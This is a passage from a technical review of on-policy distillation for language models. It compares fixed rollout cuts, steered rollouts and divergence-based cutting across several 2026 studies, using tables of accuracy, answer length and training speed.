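The same 100-token cut gained 3.5 points over full rollouts in one study and lost 6.6 in the other, but the settings differed in several ways:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | Already reasons through maths problems | Base model after 25 steps of full rollouts |
| Answers per training step | 16 | 256 |
| Training steps | 200 | 250 |
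| Typical full rollout | About 1,000 tokens | About 9,500 tokens |
| Share of it in the first 100 tokens | About a tenth | About a hundredth |
| Answer length after the fixed cut | Fell from a median of 860 tokens to 380 | Rose to an average of 20,000 tokens |

Zhou and colleagues limit their claim to students that can already reason. They cite another team's experiments with a base model, in which training on the beginnings of answers did no better than training on full rollouts. The two studies therefore agree on base models. A student that already ends its answers reliably may keep doing so without practice, but Zhang and colleagues' student apparently had not learned this yet.

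The amount of training may also matter. Zhou and colleagues used 3,200 answers in their whole run, as many as Zhang and colleagues used in 12.5 steps, though Zhou and colleagues' learning rate was much higher. In Zhang and colleagues' longer study, the fixed cut was still level with full rollouts at step 50. With more training, full rollouts might have caught up in Zhou and colleagues' setting too, although the accuracy of full rollouts there had hardly changed since the first checkpoint.

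Findings conflict on how useful the supervisor's late scores are. Zhou and colleagues describe late supervision as detrimental, but Zhang and colleagues' student learned a good deal from the later text. Neither team trained the other's student, so the results don't show which difference in the settings matters most.

A longer fixed limit on rollout length might avoid much of the damage. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes a version that keeps the first H tokens and uses compute roughly proportional to H. *Flash-OPD* (2026) sets the limit to 4,096 tokens in its comparison, which would be enough for many complete answers, including their endings.

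### Steering the rollout

Chen and colleagues let rollouts run to their end but change how the tokens are chosen. They draw each token v from a mixture of the two models:

q(v) is proportional to π(v)^(1 − η) × π*(v)^η

The student generates the text alone when η = 0, and the supervisor does when η = 1. Chen and colleagues found that η = 0.2 worked best. Suppose the student keeps repeating its final answer and has a 10% chance of stopping after each repetition, while the supervisor would have a 90% chance. At η = 0.2, the mixture has about a 21% chance of stopping each time, which reduces the chance of ten more repetitions from 35% to 9%.

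Mixing the student and supervisor resembles the variant of DAgger in which the supervisor controls a random share of the steps, except that both models influence every token. Running both models for every token would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train a third model to imitate the mixture and generate the rollouts. The student learns from the supervisor's scores on that text, with weights that partly correct for the text coming from the third model instead of the student.

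They compared steering with VETO, an existing method that leaves the rollouts to the student but trains it towards a mixture of the two models. The figures are averages over eight maths tests:

| Student | Method | Accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary rollouts | 28.5% | 16,330 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | VETO | 31.1% | 9,790 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Steered rollouts | 35.4% | 9,630 |
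| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Ordinary rollouts | 16.1% | 16,250 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | VETO | 16.1% | 13,320 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Steered rollouts | 17.5% | 12,890 |

Steering added about 13% to the training time. Doubling the number of updates on ordinary rollouts raised the larger student's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from steering. VETO shortened the answers almost as much as steering did, so the clearest benefit of steering the rollouts themselves is higher accuracy.

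However, the baseline was weak. After training on ordinary rollouts, both students' answers averaged over 16,000 tokens with a limit of about 16,400, so nearly all of them ran to the limit. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.7B student on full rollouts with the same supervisor, and about 80% of its answers ended within a limit twice as high. Training on full rollouts therefore doesn't always produce endless answers, and steering might gain less over a better-tuned baseline.

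### Cutting at a measured divergence

Some methods use a score and a threshold. In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on customer-service tasks in which it reasons and calls a software tool in each turn. They score each turn by the average log-probability that the supervisor gives to the student's tokens, and stop the rollout when the running total of these scores falls below a threshold λ.

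In failed tasks, the supervisor's log-probability fell when the student took its first wrong action and stayed lower afterwards, rather than declining steadily with the number of turns. This favours cutting rollouts based on the measured log-probability over cutting them at a fixed turn. But the difference between turns before and after the error was only 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random turn after the error scores lower than a random turn before it only 58% of the time.

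The running total also partly reflects how long the rollout has run. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the total falls even in a good rollout. In Gui and colleagues' initial measurements, the average was around −0.7 per turn. At that rate, a threshold of −2 stops the student after three turns even if it has made no mistake. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts cross the threshold after a roughly fixed number of turns.

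| Method | Tasks completed | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts | 47.7% | 1.0× |
| Fixed cut after 5 turns | 43.4% | 2.7× |
| Measured cut, λ = −2 | 45.1% | 2.9× |
| Measured cut, λ = −2, with restarts | 48.3% | 2.3× |

The measured cut did slightly better than the fixed one at a similar speed, but was still less accurate than full rollouts. Restarts recovered the lost accuracy. The next attempt at a task reuses the good opening turns of the previous attempt and begins at the weakest of them, so training gradually reaches the later turns.

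*DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the disagreement between the two models over short segments of the student's answer, usually 64 to 256 tokens. At the first segment above the threshold, it discards the rest of the answer and hands over to the supervisor, which writes a new continuation for the student to learn by behaviour cloning. Training therefore includes endings written by the supervisor.

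With a base model as the student, this method reached 20.8% on maths tests after 120 steps, compared with 14.5% for ordinary rollouts. By step 240, both were near 22%, so the handover mainly sped up learning. A trigger that reacted to single tokens reached only 16.8% at step 120. The method doesn't shorten the student's rollouts, because the student finishes each answer before the check. The supervisor must also be able to continue from the student's text, and Zhou and colleagues' measurement puts that in doubt for at least one pair of models.

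High divergence may also be the wrong signal for stopping a rollout. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stops a rollout when the divergence stays low, because the two models can agree on degraded text, and the supervisor then corrects very little. In Gui and colleagues' data, the divergence within a turn fell from 0.62 to 0.37 as the text grew longer. The hovering robot arm posed a similar problem for the TIDE score.

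Prune-OPD does the opposite and shortens rollouts when the two models' most likely tokens overlap less. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Prune-OPD often gives larger speedups than the paper's own method but can lose accuracy. Each approach may suit a different kind of failure. A sudden wrong action raises the divergence, while repetitive text can lower it, so a single upper threshold would miss the repetition.
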